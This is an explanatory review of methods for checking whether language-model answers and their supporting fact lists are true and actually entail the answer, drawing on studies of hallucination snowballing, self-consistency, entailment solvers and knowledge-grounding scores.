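The story contradicts the claim about the mayor and doesn't mention parking. Both scores are negative, so a reader has to look at the two probabilities to tell whether the story contradicts a claim or leaves it undecided. If any score is zero or negative, the program flags the summary at once. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the scores (for n scores, the nth root of their product), which a single low score pulls down sharply. It then subtracts the mean from 1 and flags the summary if the difference is 0.5 or more.

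Such a strict rule catches nearly every faulty summary but also raises many false alarms. On news summaries, HallDetect flagged 96–100% of the summaries with errors, depending on which model did the splitting, but 36–42% of the summaries it flagged had no errors. When the same small model compared each whole summary with the whole article, it caught only 52% of the faulty summaries, and 17% of its flags were false alarms. On summaries of dialogue, more than three quarters of HallDetect's flags were wrong.

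HallDetect had the best combined score on all four tests except the one on biomedical questions. But Oukelmoun and colleagues compared it only with other methods that need little computing power, running on compressed versions of small models from 2024. The results show what is possible on a home computer and are weak evidence about the best available checkers.

Longer lists are also more likely to raise a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one statement in a list of ten true ones about 40% of the time. Showing the reader which statement failed is usually more useful than rejecting the whole list.

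### Asking the same model again

A quicker check, which needs no search, is to open a new conversation and ask the model whether one of its statements is true, leaving out the original question and answer. This can work because of hallucination snowballing, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then invents false statements to fit it. The new conversation doesn't contain the wrong answer, so the model isn't biased toward supporting it.

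The evidence for this comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three types:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Was there ever a US senator from this state who went to this college? (There never was.)
- Given these 12 flights, can you get from one city to another? (You never could.)

ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before showing any working. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim in each justification, using a new session. GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677.

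Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims in this way and GPT-4 recognised 87%. ChatGPT's results ranged from 37% on prime numbers to 97% on flights. The paper's figure of 69% for ChatGPT on senators seems to be a mistake, because the underlying count, 98 out of 153, is 64%. Correcting it would lower ChatGPT's average to 66%.

A more serious limitation is that all the claims counted in these results were false. A model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%, so the study doesn't show how many true statements the check would reject. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately used questions that are hard to answer without working through the steps. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, which left far fewer false claims to catch.

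In newer models, one false statement still makes the next more likely to be false. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied open models from three families, all answering without a reasoning trace, and had Claude check their statements with web searches. In responses that mixed true and false statements, the risk of a false statement was higher after a false one than after a true one. It was 1.08 times as high for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as high for one with 8 billion parameters.

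Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable in the sense that their accuracy declines faster within a response. On questions about a wide range of topics, though, the web searches supported 75% of the statements from the largest Qwen3 model and 37% of those from the smallest. The study measured how errors follow one another, not whether a model recognises them later, so the figures of 67% and 87% describe two models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

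A model seems to catch many more false statements when it reasons before giving its verdict. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo, also an old model, caught 58% of its own hallucinations when it reasoned first and 22% when it did not.

### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

A fair test of a self-check counts its mistakes on true statements as well as false ones. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, use two scores: *Self-Known*, the share of a model's true statements that it labels as correct, and *Self-Unknown*, the share of its false statements that it labels as incorrect.

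Researchers tested ChatGPT on statements from 183 biographies it had written. People had already checked these statements. The researchers asked ChatGPT about each statement in three ways. First, they asked whether the statement was true. Second, they turned it into a question and an answer, such as "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American", and asked whether the answer was right. The third way added the option "None of the above".

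The first two versions gave similar results. With the extra option, ChatGPT changed its verdict from correct to incorrect on many true statements but almost no false ones, so this version looks worse than the others as a test of truth. Tu and colleagues prefer it because it shows which facts the model has really learned.

The researchers also derive a formula that estimates the share of true statements, σ, from the two scores. The model approves of its true statements at the rate Self-Known and of its false ones at the rate 1 − Self-Unknown, so the share it approves of overall is

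σ × Self-Known + (1 − σ) × (1 − Self-Unknown).

If the model is not overconfident, this share should equal σ. Solving for σ gives

σ = (1 − Self-Unknown) / (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known).

For a model with a Self-Known score of 0.8 and a Self-Unknown score of 0.4, the formula estimates that 75% of its statements are true. The estimates were close to the human ratings of ChatGPT's biographies. Oddly, if two models have the same Self-Known score, the formula gives a lower accuracy estimate to the one that is better at spotting its false statements. This happens because the formula assumes that the share of statements a model approves equals the share that are true, and it is no reason to prefer a model that misses its own errors. The assumption fails for overconfident models, which most need checking.

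### Measuring how far a model contradicts itself

Asking a model whether a statement is true invites it to agree. An alternative is to ask an open question and see whether the model gives the same fact again. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) does this for long responses. The model splits its response into claims and writes up to three questions about each. It then answers every question several times without seeing the response, and estimates what percentage of the answers contradict the claim or anything stated before it.

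For the claim cᵢ, with a set of questions Q, the score is

F(cᵢ) = 1 − (1/|Q|) × Σ X(A_q, C_≤i).

Here |Q| is the number of questions, A_q is the set of answers to question q, and C_≤i is the claim and all the claims before it. X is the estimated rate of contradiction, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose a claim leads to two questions. If the answers to one contradict the claim 60% of the time and the answers to the other never do, the average conflict is 0.3 and F is 0.7. The researchers call F "faithfulness", but like the tests that Parcalabescu and Frank examined, it measures only self-consistency.

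Because the formula includes earlier claims, a statement can get a low score when the error is in an earlier one. If a biography gets someone's profession wrong in its first sentence, a correct statement further down may score badly because the answers conflict with that first sentence. The estimate of contradiction can also be wrong, since it comes from the model under test.

IUQ's final score combines this conflict with how many of five sampled responses support the claim, and a conflict in one claim also affects the scores of later claims. Fan and colleagues measured the chance that a random true claim gets a better final score than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six models, IUQ averaged 0.86 on biographies and 0.74 on a wider range of topics. The best rival methods, which checked each claim against the sampled responses but asked no separate questions, reached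 0.84 and 0.72. With GPT-4o, IUQ showed no gain on biographies.

This is a small improvement for a lot of computation. GPT-4o's 485 responses contained 9,035 claims, which led to 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers, or nearly seven answers per claim. The method used about 47% more tokens than one competing method.

### Why agreement with oneself is not truth

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a false claim that their test failed to catch. GPT-4 had written that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, went to Dartmouth College. Smith never attended Dartmouth, but when asked about the claim in a new session, GPT-4 confirmed it and added that he had graduated in 1917. Asking again only made the error look more certain.

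Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like this. They asked models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each. If a model's main answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing as the main answer, they called it a *self-consistent error*. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The models tested were open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, well behind today's best. If the pattern continues, a growing share of models' errors will be self-consistent.

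A method that looks for disagreement between samples cannot find errors that are the same in every sample. On the measure used for IUQ, such a method scored 0.82–0.92 when the errors varied and 0.36–0.54 when they didn't. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on the repeated errors, scoring 0.53–0.75, but not as well as it did on errors that varied.

Different models often make different errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues detected errors better when they combined signals from the internal workings of two models, and the improvement was largest when the second model was larger and from another family. Ordinary users can't read those signals, but they can ask another company's model whether the statement is true.

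### Choosing a check

A second model without a search tool can still miss a false detail that sounds plausible. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), five models acted as sceptics and looked for 346 hallucinations without access to the correct facts. Llama 3 70B caught 51%, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of them, caught 87%. The errors they could miss were wrong numbers of about the right size. A population of 62 million for France, for example, looks as plausible as the real figure.

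| Check | Cost | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | One search per statement, plus calls to a model to write the query and read the results | Mistakes that the source shares, and invented facts that leave no trace if "undecidable" counts as a pass |
| A different or stronger model | One call per statement | Plausible details, and errors that both models make |
| The same model in a new session | One call per statement, or about seven answers with IUQ | Errors that the model repeats |

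The search need not take much time or computation. JointCQ made about five model calls per answer, against 13 for FacTool, an older system. It processed 200 answers in ten minutes on four data-centre processors, spending half of that time on searching. For one short list, the difference in computation between these checks is trivial, and a person can look up every statement.

When there are thousands of lists, a quick way to decide what to look up first is to ask the model about each statement again in a new session. If the two sessions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so that statement should be checked early. If the model repeats the statement, it may be true or it may be a repeated error, as with Willis Smith, so an important answer still needs a source.

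## Checking whether the statements support the answer

Every statement in a list can be true and the answer still wrong. Suppose a user asks which country bordering Spain has the fewest inhabitants. A model answers "Portugal" and lists five facts:

1. Portugal borders Spain.
2. Portugal has about 11 million inhabitants.
3. France borders Spain.
4. France has about 68 million inhabitants.
5. Lisbon is the capital of Portugal.

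An encyclopedia confirms all five. But the right answer is Andorra, a tiny country in the Pyrenees with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants.

### How true statements can accompany a wrong answer

The list about Spain has three faults. It includes an irrelevant fact about Lisbon, it omits Andorra, and it lacks a premise, which is a statement that an argument relies on. The missing premise is that Portugal and France are Spain's only neighbours.

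In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??*, the model that chose fluorometholone over ketotifen made much the same mistake. Its argument depended on the false premise that no other suitable drug had fewer side effects.

A model can also have all the facts it needs and draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to choose the best description of a common nuclear fission reactor. The model correctly explained that heat from fission makes steam, which drives turbines, so the reactor generates electricity only indirectly. It then rejected "heats water" and chose "generates electricity directly" as the option closest to the truth.

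How often this happens depends on the task. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model will answer correctly if its reasoning covers all the evidence a question needs. On standard sets of questions, this assumption held in more than 80% of cases.

In medicine, misapplying facts can be a bigger problem than getting them wrong. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, review the records of 277 patients in north-west England (*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*). A clinician judged that the model had identified every problem and proposed the right remedy for only 47% of the patients. Among the 178 failures, errors in applying knowledge to the patient's situation outnumbered factual errors by six to one. For instance, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them for the individual. Looking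 up the model's medical facts would probably not have caught most of these failures.

### A procedure for checking support

A checker can test for support in five steps:

1. Turn the question and answer into one declarative sentence.
2. Assume that every statement in the list is true, and ask whether the sentence could still be false.
3. If it could, name the missing statement that would rule this out.
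4. Remove the statements one at a time, and repeat the question in step 2.
5. Check whether any statement added in step 3 is true.

The first step turns the question and answer into a sentence, because a list can entail a sentence but not a one-word answer such as "Portugal". Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a model to do this, but an ordinary prompt is now enough. *CoverBench* (2024), a test of claim checking, uses one that begins "Edit the following question and answer into a declarative form" and gives one example. The sentence must keep every condition in the question, as in "Portugal has the fewest inhabitants of the countries that border Spain". A looser version, such as "Portugal is a neighbour of Spain with fewer inhabitants than France", would pass the test without answering the question.

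The five facts don't entail the full sentence, because Spain could have another neighbour with fewer people. The missing premise is "Spain borders no countries other than Portugal and France." With that premise added, the list entails the sentence, so the checker can find out which statements the argument needs.

| Statement removed | Do the others still entail the sentence? |
|---|---|
| Portugal borders Spain. | No |
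| Portugal has about 11 million inhabitants. | No |
| France borders Spain. | Yes |
| France has about 68 million inhabitants. | No |
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | Yes |
| Spain borders no countries other than Portugal and France. | No |

The fact about Lisbon was obviously unnecessary. "France borders Spain" is also unnecessary, though less obviously. If France were not a neighbour, Portugal would be the only one left and would still have the fewest inhabitants. An error in either statement would not have affected the argument. If two statements repeat each other, the checker can remove either but not both, so it is best to remove each unnecessary statement before testing the next.

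*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) automates the removal test to produce training examples. A program takes a problem, deletes a sentence that contains a number, and asks a model whether the problem can still be solved. If the model answers no, the program labels the sentence essential. Otherwise, it labels the sentence redundant.

The last step reveals the error. The added premise is false because Spain also borders Andorra. Checking only the original five statements could not have revealed this, because the one false premise was not among them.

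### Naming a useful premise

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives the example of someone who concludes from a forecast of rain that they should take an umbrella. The unstated premise is that one should take an umbrella when rain is forecast.

A premise of this "if" form can connect any list of facts to any answer, so it is a poor choice for checking facts. "If these five facts are true, Portugal has the fewest inhabitants" would complete the list about Spain, but readers can't look it up in an encyclopedia. A checker should ask for a fact they can look up, such as a complete list of Spain's neighbours.

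When a question is about the smallest, safest or best of something, the missing premise is nearly always that no other option is better. One way to test that premise is to try to support the alternatives too. *Entailer* (2022) describes a system that turns each candidate answer into a sentence, looks for premises that would support it, and chooses the answer with the best-scoring argument. The system scores whether the premises are true separately from whether the conclusion follows from them. For an open question, another model has to propose the candidates, so the system can't choose an answer that model didn't propose.

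### When a failed check does not mean a wrong answer

A list can also fail the test when the answer is right. Chen and colleagues give the example of the question "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?", which was correctly answered with "Ted Danson". The text supplied as evidence includes the fact that Danson plays Michael, but not that Michael is the villain. Their program therefore rejected the answer, which was correct given that evidence.

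People leave out premises too. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined logic puzzle solutions in which people had cited the premises behind each step. Of the 1,305 steps they could test, 230 (18%) did not follow from the cited premises, but 191 of those did follow from the puzzle's full set of premises. In one step, the writer concluded that a German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt belonged to both, but not the premise that he was a German politician.

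A missing premise is probably a bigger problem in a model's list than in Ansari and Liza's puzzles. They kept only puzzles whose premises together supported the official answer. When a model answers from memory, its premises may not support its answer, and a premise it left out may be false.

### Using a model or a solver to judge support

A person can do all this for a short list in a few minutes. For thousands of lists, a program has to judge entailment, and the simplest choice is a language model. Chen and colleagues used a small model that only judged entailment. On a standard set of reading questions, it rejected 78.5% of the proposed answers to questions that the text could not answer, and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to questions that the text could answer. Today's models are far stronger, but two pitfalls remain.

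Models confuse valid arguments with plausible ones. According to *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), they overestimate the validity of arguments that agree with what is known about the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies this with short arguments in all four combinations of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible. A model that knows Austin is the capital of Texas may therefore accept a list of statements as support for that answer even if the list doesn't establish it. Replacing names with letters, as in "Country A borders country B", should make it harder for the model to rely on what it already knows.

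The other pitfall is treating "supported" as "true". *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares two kinds of unsupported premise in arithmetic problems: those that supply a number to calculate with, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3", and those that don't, such as "Given that Wendi was born in Ohio". Whether models checked a premise depended strongly on whether they could use it. Accepting a premise without question is correct in a support check, but the separate check for truth has to catch false premises.

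A *solver*, a program that tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, is not swayed by plausibility. To test whether premises S entail a conclusion C, it adds the denial of C to the premises:

S entails C exactly when S and "not C" cannot all be true.

For the original list about Spain, the five facts and "Portugal does not have the fewest inhabitants" can all be true together, so the list fails the test. Premises that contradict each other pass the test for every answer, because they can't all be true whatever the conclusion is. Ansari and Liza therefore checked separately that the premises were consistent.

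The weak point is the translation into logic, which a language model usually does. Ansari and Liza read 50 of the translated steps that had passed and found 46 faithful to the original wording. Of the 39 steps that failed even with every premise available, 11 failed because of the model's translation, 7 because of errors in the dataset, and the other 21 because of errors in human reasoning.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) combines a solver with a model that supplies missing premises. The program translates each step of a reasoning trace into logic and tests whether it follows from what came before. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts what came before, the model proposes premises from the supplied text or from common sense, and the solver tests again. For example, "Charlie was born in 2005" does not by itself entail that Charlie was at most 18 in 2023, so the program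 adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

| Questions | Traces that pass without added premises | Traces that pass with them | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

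Almost no trace included every premise it needed. Even with the added premises, most traces failed the check, although most of the answers were right. A failed check is therefore weak evidence against an answer, and in biomedicine, answers that passed were only slightly more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Another model judged 84–93% of the common-sense premises acceptable but only 77–81% necessary, so these additions need checking too. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

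### The Knowledge Index and Information Gain

The factual score in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* is the *Knowledge Index*, the share of reasoning steps that agree with medical textbooks. For a trace of t steps,

KI = (1/t) × Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if step i agrees with the textbooks and 0 if it does not. The fluorometholone answer would score a perfect 1.

The score for progress towards the answer is *Information Gain*. After each step, a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question and the trace so far. The program multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token of the correct answer, A*:

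Pᵢ = Π p(A*ⱼ | question, steps 1 to i).

It then converts this probability into *perplexity* (PPL), a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. In the usual definition, PPLᵢ is Pᵢ to the power −1/N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer. The gain from a step is the fall in perplexity, and the final score is the average:

ΔI = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ).

The middle terms of this sum cancel, which leaves (PPL₀ − PPLₜ)/t. So the average depends only on the perplexity before the first step, the perplexity after the last step, and the number of steps. If perplexity falls from 5 to 2, a three-step trace scores 1 and a six-step trace scores 0.5. Adding harmless remarks to a trace lowers its score even if the argument is just as good. This may explain part of the drop the researchers found after training on worked examples, since they observed that the training added redundant steps.

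A more serious limitation is that the formula for Information Gain contains A*, the correct answer, so someone must already know that answer to compute the score. Information Gain is therefore useful for comparing models on an exam with an answer key, but not for checking answers to questions whose correct answers are unknown. Replacing A* with the model's own answer would only show whether the steps lead towards that answer, even if it is wrong. The Knowledge Index needs textbooks but no answer key.

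Averaged over five medical tests, the Knowledge Index had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy (1 would be a perfect match), about 0.3 higher than Information Gain's. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, the correlation was 0.897 for the Knowledge Index and 0.465 for Information Gain. On two other tests, both scores had correlations above 0.9.

These figures seem to rest on very few models. The paper doesn't identify the models behind the correlations, and its main table lists only four, all trained versions of two related 7-billion-parameter models. Recalculating from that table gives 0.99 and 0.70 for the averages, but 0.79 and 0.35 for PubMedQA, so the published figures may include other models or versions. With only four models, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. The correlations also compare whole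 models, so they suggest that models with better medical knowledge score higher, but don't show how likely an individual answer is to be wrong if it contains a false statement.

### Knowledge precision and recall

Hwang and colleagues came closer to measuring this by comparing the facts behind right and wrong answers. They first had models write a reference list of the facts each question requires. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics.

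Four models, including GPT-4o, received each question with its correct answer and listed the knowledge needed to solve it, one sentence per item. A program grouped sentences with similar meanings and kept the most typical one from each group. The resulting *Principal Knowledge Collection* has 112,780 statements for 14,043 questions, or about eight per question.

A judge model then reads another model's reasoning and marks each reference statement as used correctly, used incorrectly or not used. If K* is the set of reference statements for a question and K̂ is the set that appears in the reasoning, the two scores are:

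- Knowledge precision = (number of statements in K̂ used correctly) / (number in K̂)
- Knowledge recall = (number of statements in K* that appear in the reasoning) / (number in K*)

The question about the nuclear reactor has seven reference statements. Llama 3.1 8B used all seven correctly, for a precision and recall of 100%, but got the answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same size, used only three, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 43%, and answered correctly.

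Hwang and colleagues scored 13 open models. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision, right answers | Precision, wrong answers | Recall, right answers | Recall, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.1% | 99.5% | 87.9% | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.6% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0% | 98.2% | 60.9% | 75.8% | 49.1% |

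Most of the reference facts behind a wrong answer were correct, even for the weakest model. When Qwen2.5-32B got a question wrong, it had used about seven reference statements and misused fewer than one on average. A reader who looks up two or three facts from such an answer will probably find nothing wrong. So it is worth first using the removal test to find which statements the answer depends on, then checking all of them.

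Covering more of the reference list did not make answers more accurate. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B to prefer reasoning with high precision, one also favouring high recall and the other low recall. Recall rose from 82% to 93% in the first and fell to 74% in the second, but accuracy rose from 66% to about 70% in both. High recall shows that the reasoning included many relevant facts, but those facts may not be enough to establish the answer.

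### The weakness of a reference written by models

A reference list can be wrong. GPT-4o checked about 4,000 of the statements with web searches and passed 94.1%. The researchers reviewed 100 of those it rejected and found only 33 to be clearly false, so they estimated the real error rate at about 2%. But they did not report a similar review of the statements GPT-4o passed.

One error is in the paper's own example, a problem about water dripping from a cone. The reference gives the rate at which the volume changes with height as (π/3)r², where r is the radius of the water's surface. This treats the radius as fixed, but the radius shrinks as the water drains, and the correct rate is πr². The correct answer, −16/(3π) centimetres per minute, is one of the four options, but the reference rate leads to −16/π, which is not. A judge that followed the reference could mark correct reasoning as a mistake.

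The models that wrote the lists were also given the correct answers, so their statements may reveal the answers. One of the reactor statements is that reactors "do not generate electricity directly", which rules out Llama's answer. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B retry questions on which it had misused at least one statement, and supplied the statements it had misused or left out. It then answered 66% of those questions correctly, but some of that improvement may come from hints about the answer rather than from the missing knowledge.

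The judge is also given the correct answer, which may make it more likely to mark statements as false when the model's answer doesn't match. That would lower the precision scores of wrong answers. Gaps in the reference can raise precision, because the judge labels only the reference statements, and an invented fact that is not among them doesn't count against the model. The 87.9% precision for Qwen2.5-32B could therefore be too low or too high, and it is not the share of true statements among everything the model wrote.

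## Predicting wrong answers from faulty statements

A false statement in a list does not prove the answer wrong, so a reader who finds one needs to know how often answers with faulty lists are wrong. The knowledge precision scores in the previous section don't give this figure, because they show how many facts a model misused when its answer was wrong.

### Explanations of a supplied text

The idea of using faults in an explanation as a warning comes from Ye and Durrett's *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022). They gave language models short texts with questions about them, and had the models write an explanation either before or after each answer. They used 250 test questions from each of three sets:

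- A synthetic task with made-up facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?"
- Adversarial HotpotQA, where the answer requires facts from two paragraphs and two other paragraphs are there to mislead.
- E-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Ye and Durrett called an explanation "factual" if it was true to the supplied text, even if the text was false. An explanation would have counted as factual if it repeated one misleading paragraph's claim that Tim Minchin, an Australian comedian, was a nineteenth-century president of the United States. They called an explanation "consistent" if it supported the answer. For E-SNLI they judged only consistency, because its explanations often relied on common sense that the text couldn't confirm.

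These results are for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The last column counts factual explanations with right answers and non-factual explanations with wrong answers.

| Task and order | Right answers | Factual explanations | Explanations that support the answer | Factuality matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
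| HotpotQA, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% |

On HotpotQA with the explanation first, the percentages work out to 51 nonfactual explanations out of 250, 48 of which came with a wrong answer. Another 47 wrong answers had factual explanations. A nonfactual explanation was therefore strong evidence that the answer was wrong, while a factual one was weaker evidence that it was right (152 of 199, or 76%).

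On the synthetic task, false statements were a better warning of wrong answers when InstructGPT answered first and explained afterward, even though those explanations could not have influenced the answers. If an explanation supports a wrong answer, at least one of its statements must be false. When InstructGPT answered first, 95% of its explanations supported the answer, so nearly every wrong answer came with a false statement. When it explained first, it often stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, and a check for false statements misses that kind of error.

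### Using the warning to change the answer

On the synthetic task, a program can check factuality perfectly by comparing each sentence of the explanation with the text. Ye and Durrett had a program go through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and take the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The other two tasks needed an approximation. For HotpotQA, the program measured what share of the words in each sentence of the explanation also appeared in the best-matching paragraph. The lowest share for any sentence became the explanation's score, v. A *calibrator*, a small model that adjusts confidence, then combined v with the model's own probabilities, p:

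p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

Here W and b are numbers learned from a few dozen extra questions with known answers, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

On E-SNLI, each explanation's score was its overlap with the first of the two sentences. A calibrator trained on 128 examples raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so the explanations added about three points. On HotpotQA, the calibrator didn't change the answers but improved the selection of which questions to answer. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.8% when averaged over every cut-off, from answering only the highest-confidence questions to answering all of them.

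Word overlap is a crude test of whether an explanation is true. In one HotpotQA example, the text gives 24 as the number of volumes in a manga series, and a misleading paragraph gives 64 for a different title. InstructGPT answered 64. Its explanation differed from the correct one mainly in that number, so most of the words still matched.

### Whether recalled facts help the answer

Most people who ask a model for a list of facts have no text to check it against. *Thinking to Recall* studied questions that a model must answer from memory, mainly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

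Reasoning improved the answers, although few of the questions needed deduction. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model got 26.2% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions right, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% of the EntityQuestions questions, up from 45.7%.

To find out whether the facts themselves helped, the researchers compared them with filler of similar length. They extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave the model either the remaining facts or a repeated sentence saying there was no factual information.

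The facts helped much more than the filler on both sets, even when a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full trace.

Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla when it answered without reasoning. With filler, it named the seventh king. With a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. If true facts help a model recall an answer, false statements may well lead it to a wrong one.

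### Answers after clean and faulty traces

The researchers then collected 100 reasoning traces for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with a search tool, check each fact separately. They dropped traces that contained no facts or had facts that Gemini couldn't verify as correct or incorrect. They called a trace *clean* if all its facts were correct. A trace with at least one incorrect fact is called faulty here.

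| Questions | Right answers after clean traces | Right answers after faulty traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Answers with faulty traces were clearly wrong more often, but the verifier may account for some of the difference. It was told to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way. True but obscure facts could therefore be labeled incorrect, and they probably came up most often in questions that were hard for the model. The researchers checked only 20 labels by hand, and all were right. But a verifier that mislabeled 14% of facts would still get all 20 right about one time in 20.

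The facts also came from the model's reasoning, not from a list a user had requested. A short list of only the facts the answer needs would probably contain fewer errors, but each error would probably matter more.

### How much of the gap comes from hard questions

When a question is hard, a model can both state false facts and answer wrongly, even if the facts don't influence the answer. To control for this, the researchers compared clean and faulty traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and dropped those the model always got right or always got wrong.

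The researchers plotted each question's rate of right answers after faulty traces against its rate after clean ones, then fitted a line for each dataset. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the lines pass close to the origin, a question that the model gets right half the time after clean traces would be answered correctly about 42–43% of the time after faulty ones.

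This is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate based on as few as 10 traces is imprecise, and imprecision on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when the groups don't really differ.

A simulation in the same study gives better evidence. It estimates how accurate the model would be if a program chose among the 100 traces for each question.

| Traces to choose from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
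|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Traces that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

More than half of each gain came from choosing traces that stated any facts. Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. If 40% of the fact-stating traces for each question were faulty, the extra 1.4 points would mean that clean traces did about 3.5 points better than faulty ones on the same question, whereas the gap across all EntityQuestions traces was 39 points.

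Most of that gap therefore seems to come from differences between questions. A faulty list is still just as useful as a warning, since the answer is equally likely to be wrong however the error arose. But finding a clean list for the same question won't improve the answer much. To learn whether a false statement changed an answer, researchers need a different kind of experiment, in which they alter the statement and see what the model does.

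### A screening decision

Suppose a program checks the facts behind 1,000 answers and rejects every answer with a faulty list. The rates from *Thinking to Recall* show what this would achieve, given an assumption about how many lists are faulty. With the EntityQuestions rates and 40% faulty lists, the calculation goes as follows:

- 600 answers have clean lists. Of these, 71.1% are right, which gives 427 right and 173 wrong.
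- 400 answers have faulty lists. Of these, 32.2% are right, which gives 129 right and 271 wrong.

The program rejects 271 of the 444 wrong answers, or 61%. It also rejects 129 right answers, which is 23% of the right answers and about 13% of all questions. Of the answers that remain, 71% are right, compared with 56% before.

The same rule does much less for SimpleQA-Verified, where most answers are wrong even when the facts are correct.

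| Per 1,000 answers | EntityQuestions, 40% faulty | SimpleQA-Verified, 40% faulty | SimpleQA-Verified, 75% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 61% | 46% | 79% |
| Right answers discarded | 23% | 30% | 66% |
| Accuracy before | 56% | 35% | 30% |
| Accuracy of what remains | 71% | 41% | 41% |

The last column is included because 40% may be too low an estimate of the share of faulty traces for SimpleQA-Verified. In the simulation, traces with facts were right 30.2% of the time, and the accuracies of clean and faulty traces average to that figure only if about 75% of the traces are faulty. The same calculation gives about a third for EntityQuestions. Both estimates are rough, because the simulation weighted every question equally and the audit did not.

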